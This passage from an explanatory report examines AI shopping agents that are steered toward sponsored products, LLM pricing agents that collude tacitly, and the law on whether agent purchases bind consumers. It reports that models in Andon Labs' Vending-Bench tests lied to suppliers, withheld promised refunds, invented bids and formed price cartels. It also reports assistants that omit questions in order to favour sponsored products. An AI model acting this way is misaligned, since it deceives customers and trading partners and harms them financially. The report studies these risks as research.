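|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that shows sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that actively promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
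| Chat that promotes sponsored books and hides the intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first in the chat made little difference, but active promotion nearly tripled the rate seen with search. The five models did not differ significantly. Models therefore vary much less when a company tells them outright to persuade than when it gives them a hint, as in the flight tests.

Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely than the others to swap their book for a dollar. When participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. These results give no clear evidence that persuasion left people with books they valued less. However, the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and charged nothing for them, whereas a company would promote the products with the highest margins.

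An assistant can also steer a shopper without praising any product. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question, and a separate model then recommended one of two products without knowing which was sponsored. Suppose headphones A have much better sound (an invented label for the feature on which A wins), headphones B are more comfortable, and their batteries are equally good. If the assistant asks "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?", a shopper who cares mainly about sound may honestly answer "comfort", and the recommender then picks B. Someone who reads the conversation will find that the recommendation follows from the answer, but the fault is that the assistant never asked about sound.

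When Li instructed the questioner to leave out the rival product's main strength, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but told the model to stay helpful, had no effect. The test used only 40 cases and invented shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but not that any company uses it.

Personalisation makes steering harder to detect. Suppose a commission raises the chance that an agent buys the more expensive of two cartridges from 50% to 60%. A user who orders 12 times would get about seven expensive cartridges instead of six, which could easily be due to chance. The difference would be obvious over 10,000 similar orders, but orders are not similar when each agent uses different information about its user. If one neighbour pays $58 and another $35, the provider can attribute the difference to their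 purchase histories. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that more detailed and persistent personalisation could make steering less visible.

Researchers outside the company also have trouble detecting commercial influence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's assistants three times each. The recommended products often changed between attempts, even though the researchers were logged out and had no chat history. An auditor would have to separate any commercial influence from this random variation. Testing through a company's API, the interface it offers software developers, is easier but can give misleading results. When asked the same question moments apart, the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed.

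### Wary agents, labels and competition

Some evidence suggests that agents protect their users from advertising. In the mock-shop experiments, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, whereas many human shoppers hardly notice such labels. This protection requires a visible label, and most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found had none. It also protects users from sellers and platforms, but not from the agent's provider. In the flight tests, the models could identify the sponsoring airlines but favoured them because their instructions suggested it.

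There is less evidence for disclosure to the user. In the book experiment, labels and an advance warning reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels did help more people recognise the promotion, so they may still inform users even if they don't change choices. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every ad in a tool's results carry a standard tag with the advertiser, the reason for its selection and the link's destination. The user's software could then display the tag whatever the model wrote, though nobody has yet shown that people would act on it.

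Users can also defend themselves. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. The table may have contributed little, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable option suits a cartridge with a known model number, but not a purchase where the user needs help judging quality. A person in financial distress is also unlikely to think of asking this way.

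Maier and colleagues expect competition to limit the damage in the long run. Comparison sites such as Skyscanner appeared when air fares became hard to compare, and similar services could check what assistants recommend. If a second opinion costs a fraction of a cent, a provider that steers people to overpriced products should lose customers. The argument is plausible, and ChatGPT and Gemini draw on such different sources that a second assistant would often add new information. But the argument rests on an analogy with air travel, and no experiment has tested it on agents.

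Competition also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. In the book experiment, people were more satisfied with the chatbots than with search, even when the chatbots were steering them. Users who do notice may still find it hard to leave. An agent that has a record of a household's printers, clothing sizes and past orders is more useful than a new one, and the CMA warns that users may not be able to take that record to a rival.

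## Agents that set prices and answer customers for businesses

Even an agent that serves its user faithfully can only choose among the prices sellers charge, and some sellers now let AI set those prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

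A business may tell its agent little more than to make a profit. That instruction is as incomplete as a shopper's "Reorder ink, at most $60". The owner assumes that the shop will pay the refunds it promises and won't fix prices with competitors, but an agent that considers only profit may find that dealing honestly reduces it.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two shops buy the same ink cartridge for $20 and can charge $30 or $40. Each shop's weekly sales and profit depend on the prices both shops choose.

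| Prices | Shop 1 sells | Shop 2 sells | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $30 | 50 | 50 | $500 | $500 |
| Both charge $40 | 40 | 40 | $800 | $800 |
| Shop 1 charges $30, Shop 2 charges $40 | 90 | 5 | $900 | $100 |

If the shops compete for only one week, each does better at $30 whatever the other charges, so both charge $30. If they compete every week, Shop 1 also has to consider how Shop 2 will respond. Cutting the price from $40 to $30 earns Shop 1 an extra $100 this week. But if Shop 2 then charges $30 for even one week, and Shop 1 stays at $30, Shop 1 makes $500 that week instead of $800 and ends up $200 worse off overall. Two shops that both expect this will stay at $40 without ever speaking to each other.

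Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay $10 more for each of 80 cartridges a week, and 20 people who would have bought at $30 go without. A shopper's agent can't avoid the higher price by comparing the two shops or by keeping to a $60 limit.

### Algorithms that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn to do this without instructions. They used Q-learning, an older method in which an algorithm keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. Two firms each chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the algorithm updates the score of the price it has just charged:

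new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The last term lets the algorithm learn about price wars. If a price cut leads to the rival also charging a low price, the best score in that situation is low, which lowers the score of the cut. The algorithms start with no knowledge of demand or of each other. They choose prices at random at first, then choose the highest-scoring price more and more often.

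Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Monopoly profit is what each firm would earn if a single owner set both prices to maximise their joint profit. If the two ink shops averaged $755 a week each, the gain would be (755 − 500) / (800 − 500), or 85%. The gain also averaged 85% in the researchers' main experiment, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

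High profits could also mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. In a common case, both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1.00. The other responded by cutting its price about 13%, to 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut, earned little more than the competitive profit.

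The algorithms learned slowly, however. At a middling setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Their learned behavior also depended on the rival they had trained with. When they were paired with new rivals, the profit gain dropped to about 20% before recovering.

### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without this training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent knew its own cost, sales and profits, and saw both firms' recent prices. It could leave notes for its next turn but could not contact the other agent. Its main instruction was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run".

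The researchers tried two versions of the rest of the instruction. In one, they repeated the profit goal and told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's. A shop owner would probably see nothing improper in either version.

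Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instruction and a high level of reasoning.

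| | Average price (cost = 1.00) | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The profit gain is (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or 43%. The same gain would give each ink shop about $628 a week. But average prices rose 71% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so a measure based on profit can understate how far prices have moved.

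### Whether this would happen in real markets

Real markets have more sellers, a mixture of pricing software and costs that keep changing. Calvano and colleagues raised some of these doubts. A seller whose rival cuts its price may not know whether the rival's costs have fallen or the rival is trying to take customers. When one firm entered and left their simulated market at random, the profit gain dropped below 60% and the punishments became mild.

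Differences between sellers can also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that valued future profit with one instructed to maximise only immediate profit. The second agent kept trying to undercut the first, which made high prices harder to sustain. Collusion also weakened when one agent had more data than the other.

Milder differences in instructions seem to matter less. Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and the average price barely changed. When they paired an agent given the first version of the instruction with one given the second, prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. Sellers therefore have some reason to prefer the second, more competitive version, although two agents given it still charge more than the competitive price.

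Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms ended up close to the competitive price. With language models, the outcome depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including the rival's, and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results, and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

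A seller of cheap goods such as ink may well choose the 25-period design because it needs far fewer calls to the model. Customers would benefit, though that would not be the seller's reason for choosing it.

There is little field evidence on language models. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams, Fang and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Collusion could explain this, but the software could equally be better at working out what customers will pay. The experiments show that collusion is possible with ordinary instructions and current technology, but they can't show how common it is.

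### Why competition law has trouble with it

Competition law mainly targets agreements. The owners of the two ink shops form a cartel if they phone each other and settle on $40. They have generally done nothing illegal if each watches the other's price and independently stays at $40, since a shop must be free to look at its competitors' prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that their algorithms leave no trace of concerted action for an authority to find.

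Authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely keep it up, an assumption that pricing agents that learn now weaken. They have also tolerated it because a remedy is hard to design. Although a court can order two owners to stop talking to each other, it can hardly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices.

Intent is also hard to establish. Fish and colleagues describe a cautious merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead to collusion, and they print its answer, which is no. Several merchants could each get that reassurance, use the model in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. The researchers also quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark concerns what a company should know about its own software, and it doesn't mean that high prices amount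 to an agreement.

An authority can test software in a way it cannot test a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies demand a firm's algorithm and run it in a simulation of the industry. For language models, the findings of Bichler and colleagues imply that the agency would need the whole system, including what data the model receives and how often it acts.

### A real shop that gave too much away

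Some agents run a whole business and deal with its customers. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), under its instructions the model owned a vending machine, had to "generate profits from it" by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Decoder reported that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack.

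The shop lost money. Claudius gave discounts and sold goods below cost, including tungsten cubes that employees had persuaded it to stock. It also invented a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo, and on 1 April it insisted it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, according to Particle News.

The instruction to make a profit did little harm to customers here, because the model was too accommodating towards them. The shop bore most of the loss. The invented payment account could have been more serious, since a customer who pays into the wrong account may not get the money back.

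In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, software for keeping customer records and stricter procedures. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. The Decoder noted that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Futurism reported that a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom also lost money.

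The real-world trials have been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with just over $14,000 in total sales.

### A simulated business with a harsher goal

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending business for a simulated year. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and is scored only on the final balance. TechFeed describes a competitive version, called Arena, in which several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

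Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in February 2026, finished with an average of about $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. It kept some of that money by not paying refunds. According to the business magazine Inc., it offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model praised "Refund Avoidance" in its end-of-year review for saving hundreds of dollars. If every refund had been $3.50, a saving of $350 would mean 100 customers did not get refunds, and few people would pursue a $3.50 claim.

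The same model got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from them. In Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Competition law was written for explicit agreements like this one, and the agents' emails would be good evidence of it to anyone who read them.

Companies' chatbots have also misinformed real customers about refunds. The one in Moffatt v. Air Canada apparently did so by mistake, whereas Opus 4.6 broke a promise to save money.

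### What newer models do

Later models have not improved steadily. The table lists what the models did in Andon Labs' tests, according to the company or press reports. Each model's goal was to make as much money as possible in a simulated business.

| Model | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Price cartels, lies about refunds, use of supplies to control a rival's prices |
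| Claude Opus 4.8 | Price fixing, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Price fixing, a lie to a supplier about a competing quote, a plan to make a rival dependent on it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, broken deals with rivals, ignored complaints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price and then undercut it |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes the model as better behaved but less successful as a business, although in one example it knowingly fixed prices. The improvement in behavior did not carry over to Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), it was the only model to initiate price collusion in Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

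Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic presented it as the least deceptive of its recent models. It set a record average of $11,182 when it ran a business without rival agents. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but the customers still lost money.

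In Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5, with about $7,400 against $7,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Customers benefit when a cartel member sells below the agreed price, so a model that kept all its agreements, including those with rivals, would not always be better for them.

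### The goal, the rivals and the length of the run

The vending results are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat customers in an ordinary shop. Few shop owners would tell an employee to do whatever it takes, and a model may treat a simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The agent in Project Vend had a milder instruction and was too generous, but it was also an older model dealing with real customers, so the wording may not explain the difference. The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues is a cleaner test because only the wording changed, and a couple of harmless-looking sentences moved prices substantially.

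Andon Labs scores agents by their bank balance, which is immediately higher if an agent withholds a refund than if it pays one. A real shop that withheld a refund might later lose the customer, get a bad review or pay a fine, but an agent will take those costs into account only if they affect the score it is trying to maximise.

Competition can encourage or reduce price-fixing. An agent needs a rival to fix prices with, and Arena puts all the machines in one place, where price wars give the agents a strong reason to agree to stop undercutting each other. But adding competitors reduced collusion among the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied. Agents can withhold refunds or lie to suppliers whether or not they have rivals.

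A long run gives an agent more opportunities to profit from bad conduct. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026), a Vending-Bench run lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other tests listed. A short customer-service test might have revealed Opus 4.6 withholding one $3.50 refund, but not the habit that saved it hundreds of dollars. In the ink example, a shop keeps its price at $40 only because there will be another week. None of these tests varied run length on its own, so its effect on conduct towards customers is unknown.

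A business can take some of these decisions away from the agent. If a fixed rule had paid every refund as soon as the agent promised it, Opus 4.6 could not have promised the $3.50 and then withheld it, although an agent could still avoid paying refunds by not promising them. Prices are harder to control this way. A rule that capped the ink at $30 would prevent the collusion, but the owner would have to know that $30 was the competitive price and be willing to give up $300 a week.

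## Whether the consumer is bound by the agent's purchase

A business can override the software that sets its prices, but a consumer who has delegated a purchase may not learn what the agent bought until the parcel arrives. In version A of the ink example, the agent bought a $55 cartridge for the wrong printer, and in version B it bought a $240 printer despite the $60 limit. If the order created a contract, the user owes the shop the price and needs a way to recover it, such as a right to cancel or a claim against the provider. If there is no contract, the shop must return the money and the user must return the goods.

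Most of the law that decides this predates AI shopping agents. The newer rules are models, which bind nobody until a legislature adopts them.

### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, known as the principal. If the user sends a housekeeper to buy the ink on the household's account, with the same instructions, the housekeeper has authority to buy ink for up to $60, and a purchase within that authority binds the user. If the housekeeper instead buys a $240 printer, which is outside that authority, the user has to pay only if they decide to keep it or if they gave the shop reason to believe that the housekeeper was authorized to buy such things, for instance by paying for similar purchases before. Lawyers call the second case apparent authority. Otherwise the shop must seek compensation from the housekeeper, who claimed authority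 they did not have. If the housekeeper carelessly buys the wrong cartridge, the user may also have a claim against them.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot hold authority, pay damages or appear in court. In the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that the software has a will. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) similarly compares a company's chatbot to a vending machine or a parking meter, because the company makes the contract through it. Whether the chatbot can bind the company depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to do so.

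Treating software as a tool makes contracts easy to form, since nobody has to ask what the software had authority to do. But the user loses the protection that limits on authority provide. A $60 limit given to a housekeeper restricts what the housekeeper can commit the user to, whereas the same limit typed into an AI agent is a setting on the user's own tool. The shop usually can't see that setting, and people generally bear the consequences when their own tools malfunction. The user also can't sue the software, as they could sue a housekeeper who overspent. They may have a claim against the provider, but its liability depends on its contract with the user and on other areas of law.

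### Electronic agents in US law

Forty-nine of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The 1999 Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. An AI shopping agent probably qualifies, as does the software behind an ordinary online shop.

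Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The Act's official commentary treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's act, because the agent is their tool. On this approach, the user ordered the wrong cartridge in version A and the printer in version B.

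Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must notify the other party promptly once they learn of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no review page. Someone who printed a few documents on an unwanted printer before complaining would probably lose the right to undo the purchase.

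The law is less clear when the user's own agent makes the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule broadly, so that individuals can avoid an agent's purchases if they had no chance to prevent or correct a mistake. One argument for this reading is that if the agent's acts count as the user's, its errors should too. However, most online shops show a review page before payment. If the agent's clicks through that page count as the user's, the user had a chance to correct the error. The argument therefore helps only at shops without such a page. To protect users at shops that have one, a court would have to ask whether a human had that chance. The Act gives some support for this, because the right belongs to an individual.

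On that reading, the user is bound in both A and B if the agent asked them to confirm the order, even though Yan's experiment with unrequested travel insurance showed that people readily approve things they did not ask for. If the agent did not ask, the user can return either the cartridge or the printer. Neither the size of the mistake nor the $60 limit affects the result. The Future of Privacy Forum cites this rule as one reason many agents still do not operate fully independently.

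When section 10 gives no right to undo the transaction, the ordinary law of mistake applies. US courts generally release a party who alone was mistaken if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. They do not release a party who took on the risk of the mistake, and a shop could argue that anyone who delegates a purchase to software known to make errors has taken on that risk.

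### Quoine v. B2C2

A rule that depends on what the other party knew is hard to apply when a program acts for that party. Singapore's highest court faced this problem after two programs traded at a price that no person would have accepted.

In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed several passwords but neglected to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Quoine itself made about 98% of the trades that kept its exchange supplied with offers, so the offers gradually ran out. On 19 April, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as unable to cover their loans, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. The trading firm B2C2 was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. Over 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled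 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed its software, set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback because the program based its prices on other traders' orders and would have stopped working without them. He knew the exchange might run out of orders but saw no real possibility of anyone trading at that price.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that trades made by the parties' programs were binding. The parties had chosen to trade this way without knowing when a contract would arise or on what terms, and they had not agreed on a right to review it before it became binding. Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake about the price. In Singapore, such a mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a term and the other party actually knew about it. A court can also set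 a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The majority therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted. The programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the judges looked to the person who had written B2C2's program. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he or B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades would also have counted. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to protect the firm in unexpected conditions, so the defence failed. The majority added that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

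Both parts of this reasoning would count against the ink user. In a dispute with a shop, the relevant programmer is whoever built the shop's order page. That person expects orders for $240 printers and $55 cartridges from people who want them, and has no reason to think that only mistaken buyers will place one. The user mistakenly assumed that the agent would pick the right cartridge or keep to the limit, which resembles the customers' trust in the exchange. Under an English precedent that the majority cited, a contract is still binding despite this kind of mistaken assumption, even if the other party knows about it.

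Jonathan Mance dissented. No programmer can foresee a particular breakdown, so very few mistakes could satisfy the majority's test. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's email to Quoine the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", showed the answer. Mance thought a court could undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or a third party. The majority objected that undoing them would give the parties a chance to reconsider, which they had never bargained for.

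Mance's test suits a price 250 times too high, because the error is obvious from the trade. An order for a printer at its normal price of $240 looks like any other, unless the reasonable shopkeeper also learns about the $60 limit. With that knowledge, version B looks like a fundamental error, and a shop could take back an unopened printer without much loss. People make the mistake in version A every day and are still bound by the contract, so his dissent would probably not help the consumer there.

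The majority's test is harder to apply when a system has learned its behaviour. The judges stressed that B2C2's software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, whereas an AI agent that buys a printer has not been specifically programmed to do so. Even the trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that might "have a mind of its own". A provider may know from testing that some orders will be mistakes, but that is well short of knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept a particular offer.

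Sellers can also benefit from exploitation that nobody planned. Suppose a shop's sales agent learns from many conversations that some buying agents accept a printer when the ink is out of stock, and starts offering them printers. Under the majority's test, the shop would probably keep the money because no programmer intended this. It might lose the money if a programmer had planned the tactic. It might also lose it if the shop's managers noticed the pattern in their records and let the agent carry on, because the majority counts what the people running a program learn before the contract.

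### The UN rule on unexpected actions

The UN's Model Law directly addresses unexpected actions. UNCITRAL (2024) adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems whose output varies. It applies to consumer purchases as well as trade between businesses, although a country's consumer protection law takes precedence.

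Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, for example in a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The provider has more control over a shopping agent than its user does, but the user sets the task and receives the goods, so the user's link will usually be stronger. Article 7 also rules out the defence that the outcome was unexpected. A user who wants to escape the contract has to rely on other law, such as the law of mistake, or on Article 8.

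Article 8 is optional, and the official text prints it in square brackets. Some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law sufficient and feared that a new rule would interfere with it. Applied to a purchase, the article prevents the shop from relying on the agent's order if two conditions hold:

- the user "could not reasonably have expected the action", and
- the shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

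The article applies whether the surprising result comes from a learned system working as designed, a programming error or outside interference. The guide records a view expressed during drafting that an action is unexpected if the party would not have made the contract, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms.

Version A probably fails the first condition. The user would not knowingly have ordered a cartridge that doesn't fit, but agents often choose unsuitable products, and a reasonable user might expect that to happen occasionally. Information about the system can also be relevant, so a provider that warns users about errors may make it harder for them to rely on Article 8. The shop also could not have known that the cartridge was wrong.

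Version B probably meets the first condition, since few people who ask for ink at $60 would expect a printer at $240. It fails the second at an ordinary shop, which sees only an order for a printer. The user is therefore bound in both versions, unless the shop had reason to know about the limit. The shop might have learned the limit from a signed mandate sent with the order, or from the user's agent, if it mentioned the $60 while bargaining with the shop's agent. Showing the shop the limit may therefore protect the user legally against a $240 order, but the user may also pay more for the ink, as buyers did in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining tests.

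If the shop's agent saw the limit but no person at the shop did, a court would have to decide whether the shop knew about it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for working out a user's state of mind from how the system was designed and deployed, but left the matter to judges.

The definition of "unexpected" is also unsettled. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for contracts between businesses, offers three definitions, which give different results when applied to the ink order.

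| An action is unexpected if it | Version A: wrong cartridge | Version B: printer |
|---|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Only if the contract with the shop specifies the printer | Only if the contract with the shop contains the limit |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably not unexpected | Probably unexpected |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set | Arguable, since the agent kept to the limit but missed the objective | Unexpected |

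The third definition protects the user best, but it puts the risk on a shop that may know nothing about the user's settings. Businesses that trade regularly can agree on such settings beforehand, but a consumer buying ink from an unfamiliar shop has no practical way to do so.

### The European model rules

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, has written rules specifically for consumers. Its earlier *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attributed an automated decision to its operator. In November 2023, while the institute was still preparing the consumer rules, Twigg-Flesner's *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023) listed unexpected decisions as part of a "big question" that remained. The institute adopted the rules, which have 25 articles in five chapters, on 15 April 2025, according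 to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

The rules call a consumer's agent a digital assistant and its provider a supplier. They cover both the contract under which the consumer gets the assistant and the contracts the consumer then makes with its help. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Under Article 6, suppliers must include a confirmation step or a chance to object, or else let consumers opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 address conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users if the supplier learns of problematic trading partners. These articles could help with the commission in version D and the dishonest seller in version C.

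Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations. Version B seems to be a clear case. Version A depends on which expectation counts. A person who orders ink through an agent reasonably expects a cartridge that fits, but anyone who knows how agents perform also expects an occasional wrong one. If the user confirmed the cartridge under Article 6, the purchase would be even harder to call unexpected.

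The institute describes this limit by how the assistant behaved, without the UN rule's condition about what the seller knew. If Article 22 works that way, the user escapes the contract for the printer even though the shop did nothing wrong. Sophia Tang, a law professor, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the institute's webinar. The rules also have a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, which might let the shop recover its loss from the provider. Tang thought some liability provisions could burden suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some rules might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

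Tang also questioned whether the institute had moved away from agency law. The institute treats the assistant as a tool, but Article 22 resembles the limit on a housekeeper's authority. The resemblance is incomplete because a shop that could reasonably rely on the housekeeper's apparent authority can still enforce the contract. An equivalent rule for AI agents would protect shops that received an ordinary-looking order and had no reason to suspect a problem.

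Twigg-Flesner's *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* recommends the rules as a template for the UK. Existing British law may already release the consumer from the purchase on other grounds. CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that an online seller must give consumers the product's main characteristics and total price directly before they order. The consumer must also explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button with a label such as "Buy now". If the seller does not ensure this, the contract does not bind the consumer. EU law has a similar rule.

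These requirements assume that a person places the order. If an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement, the user is bound in both A and B. Otherwise, the user is bound in neither, and could also back out of an order that went as intended. CMS calls the position uncertain and suggests that regulators might allow sellers to give the required information to the agent. That would be practical for routine purchases, but it would remove the only point at which the law ensures that a person sees the price.

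### Where the answers part

The table compares the results when the user's agent buys from an ordinary shop without asking for confirmation and the user complains before using the goods.

| Rule | Version A: wrong cartridge, $55 | Version B: printer, $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if a housekeeper had made the purchase | Probably bound | Not bound, unless the housekeeper had apparent authority |
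| US error rule, if a person must have the chance to correct | Not bound | Not bound |
| US error rule, if the agent's chance is enough | Bound, unless the law of mistake helps | Bound, unless the law of mistake helps |
| Singapore Court of Appeal, majority | Bound | Bound |
| Singapore Court of Appeal, dissent | Probably bound | Possibly not bound |
| UN model law with Article 8 | Bound | Bound, unless the shop had reason to know about the limit |
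| European model rules, Article 22 | Uncertain | Probably not bound |
| UK order rules | Depends on whether the agent's click counts | Depends on whether the agent's click counts |

Only some of these rules treat the printer differently from the cartridge. Under the US error rule and the UK order rules, the outcome depends on how the order was placed, so it is the same whether the agent misread a model number or spent four times the limit. These rules are fairly easy to apply because a court needs only the record of the screens and clicks. Under Article 22 and the Singapore dissent, the outcome depends on how far the result was from what the user wanted. This test fits the harm better but requires proof of what the user told the agent. The guide to the UN model law expressly leaves the burden of proof to other law.

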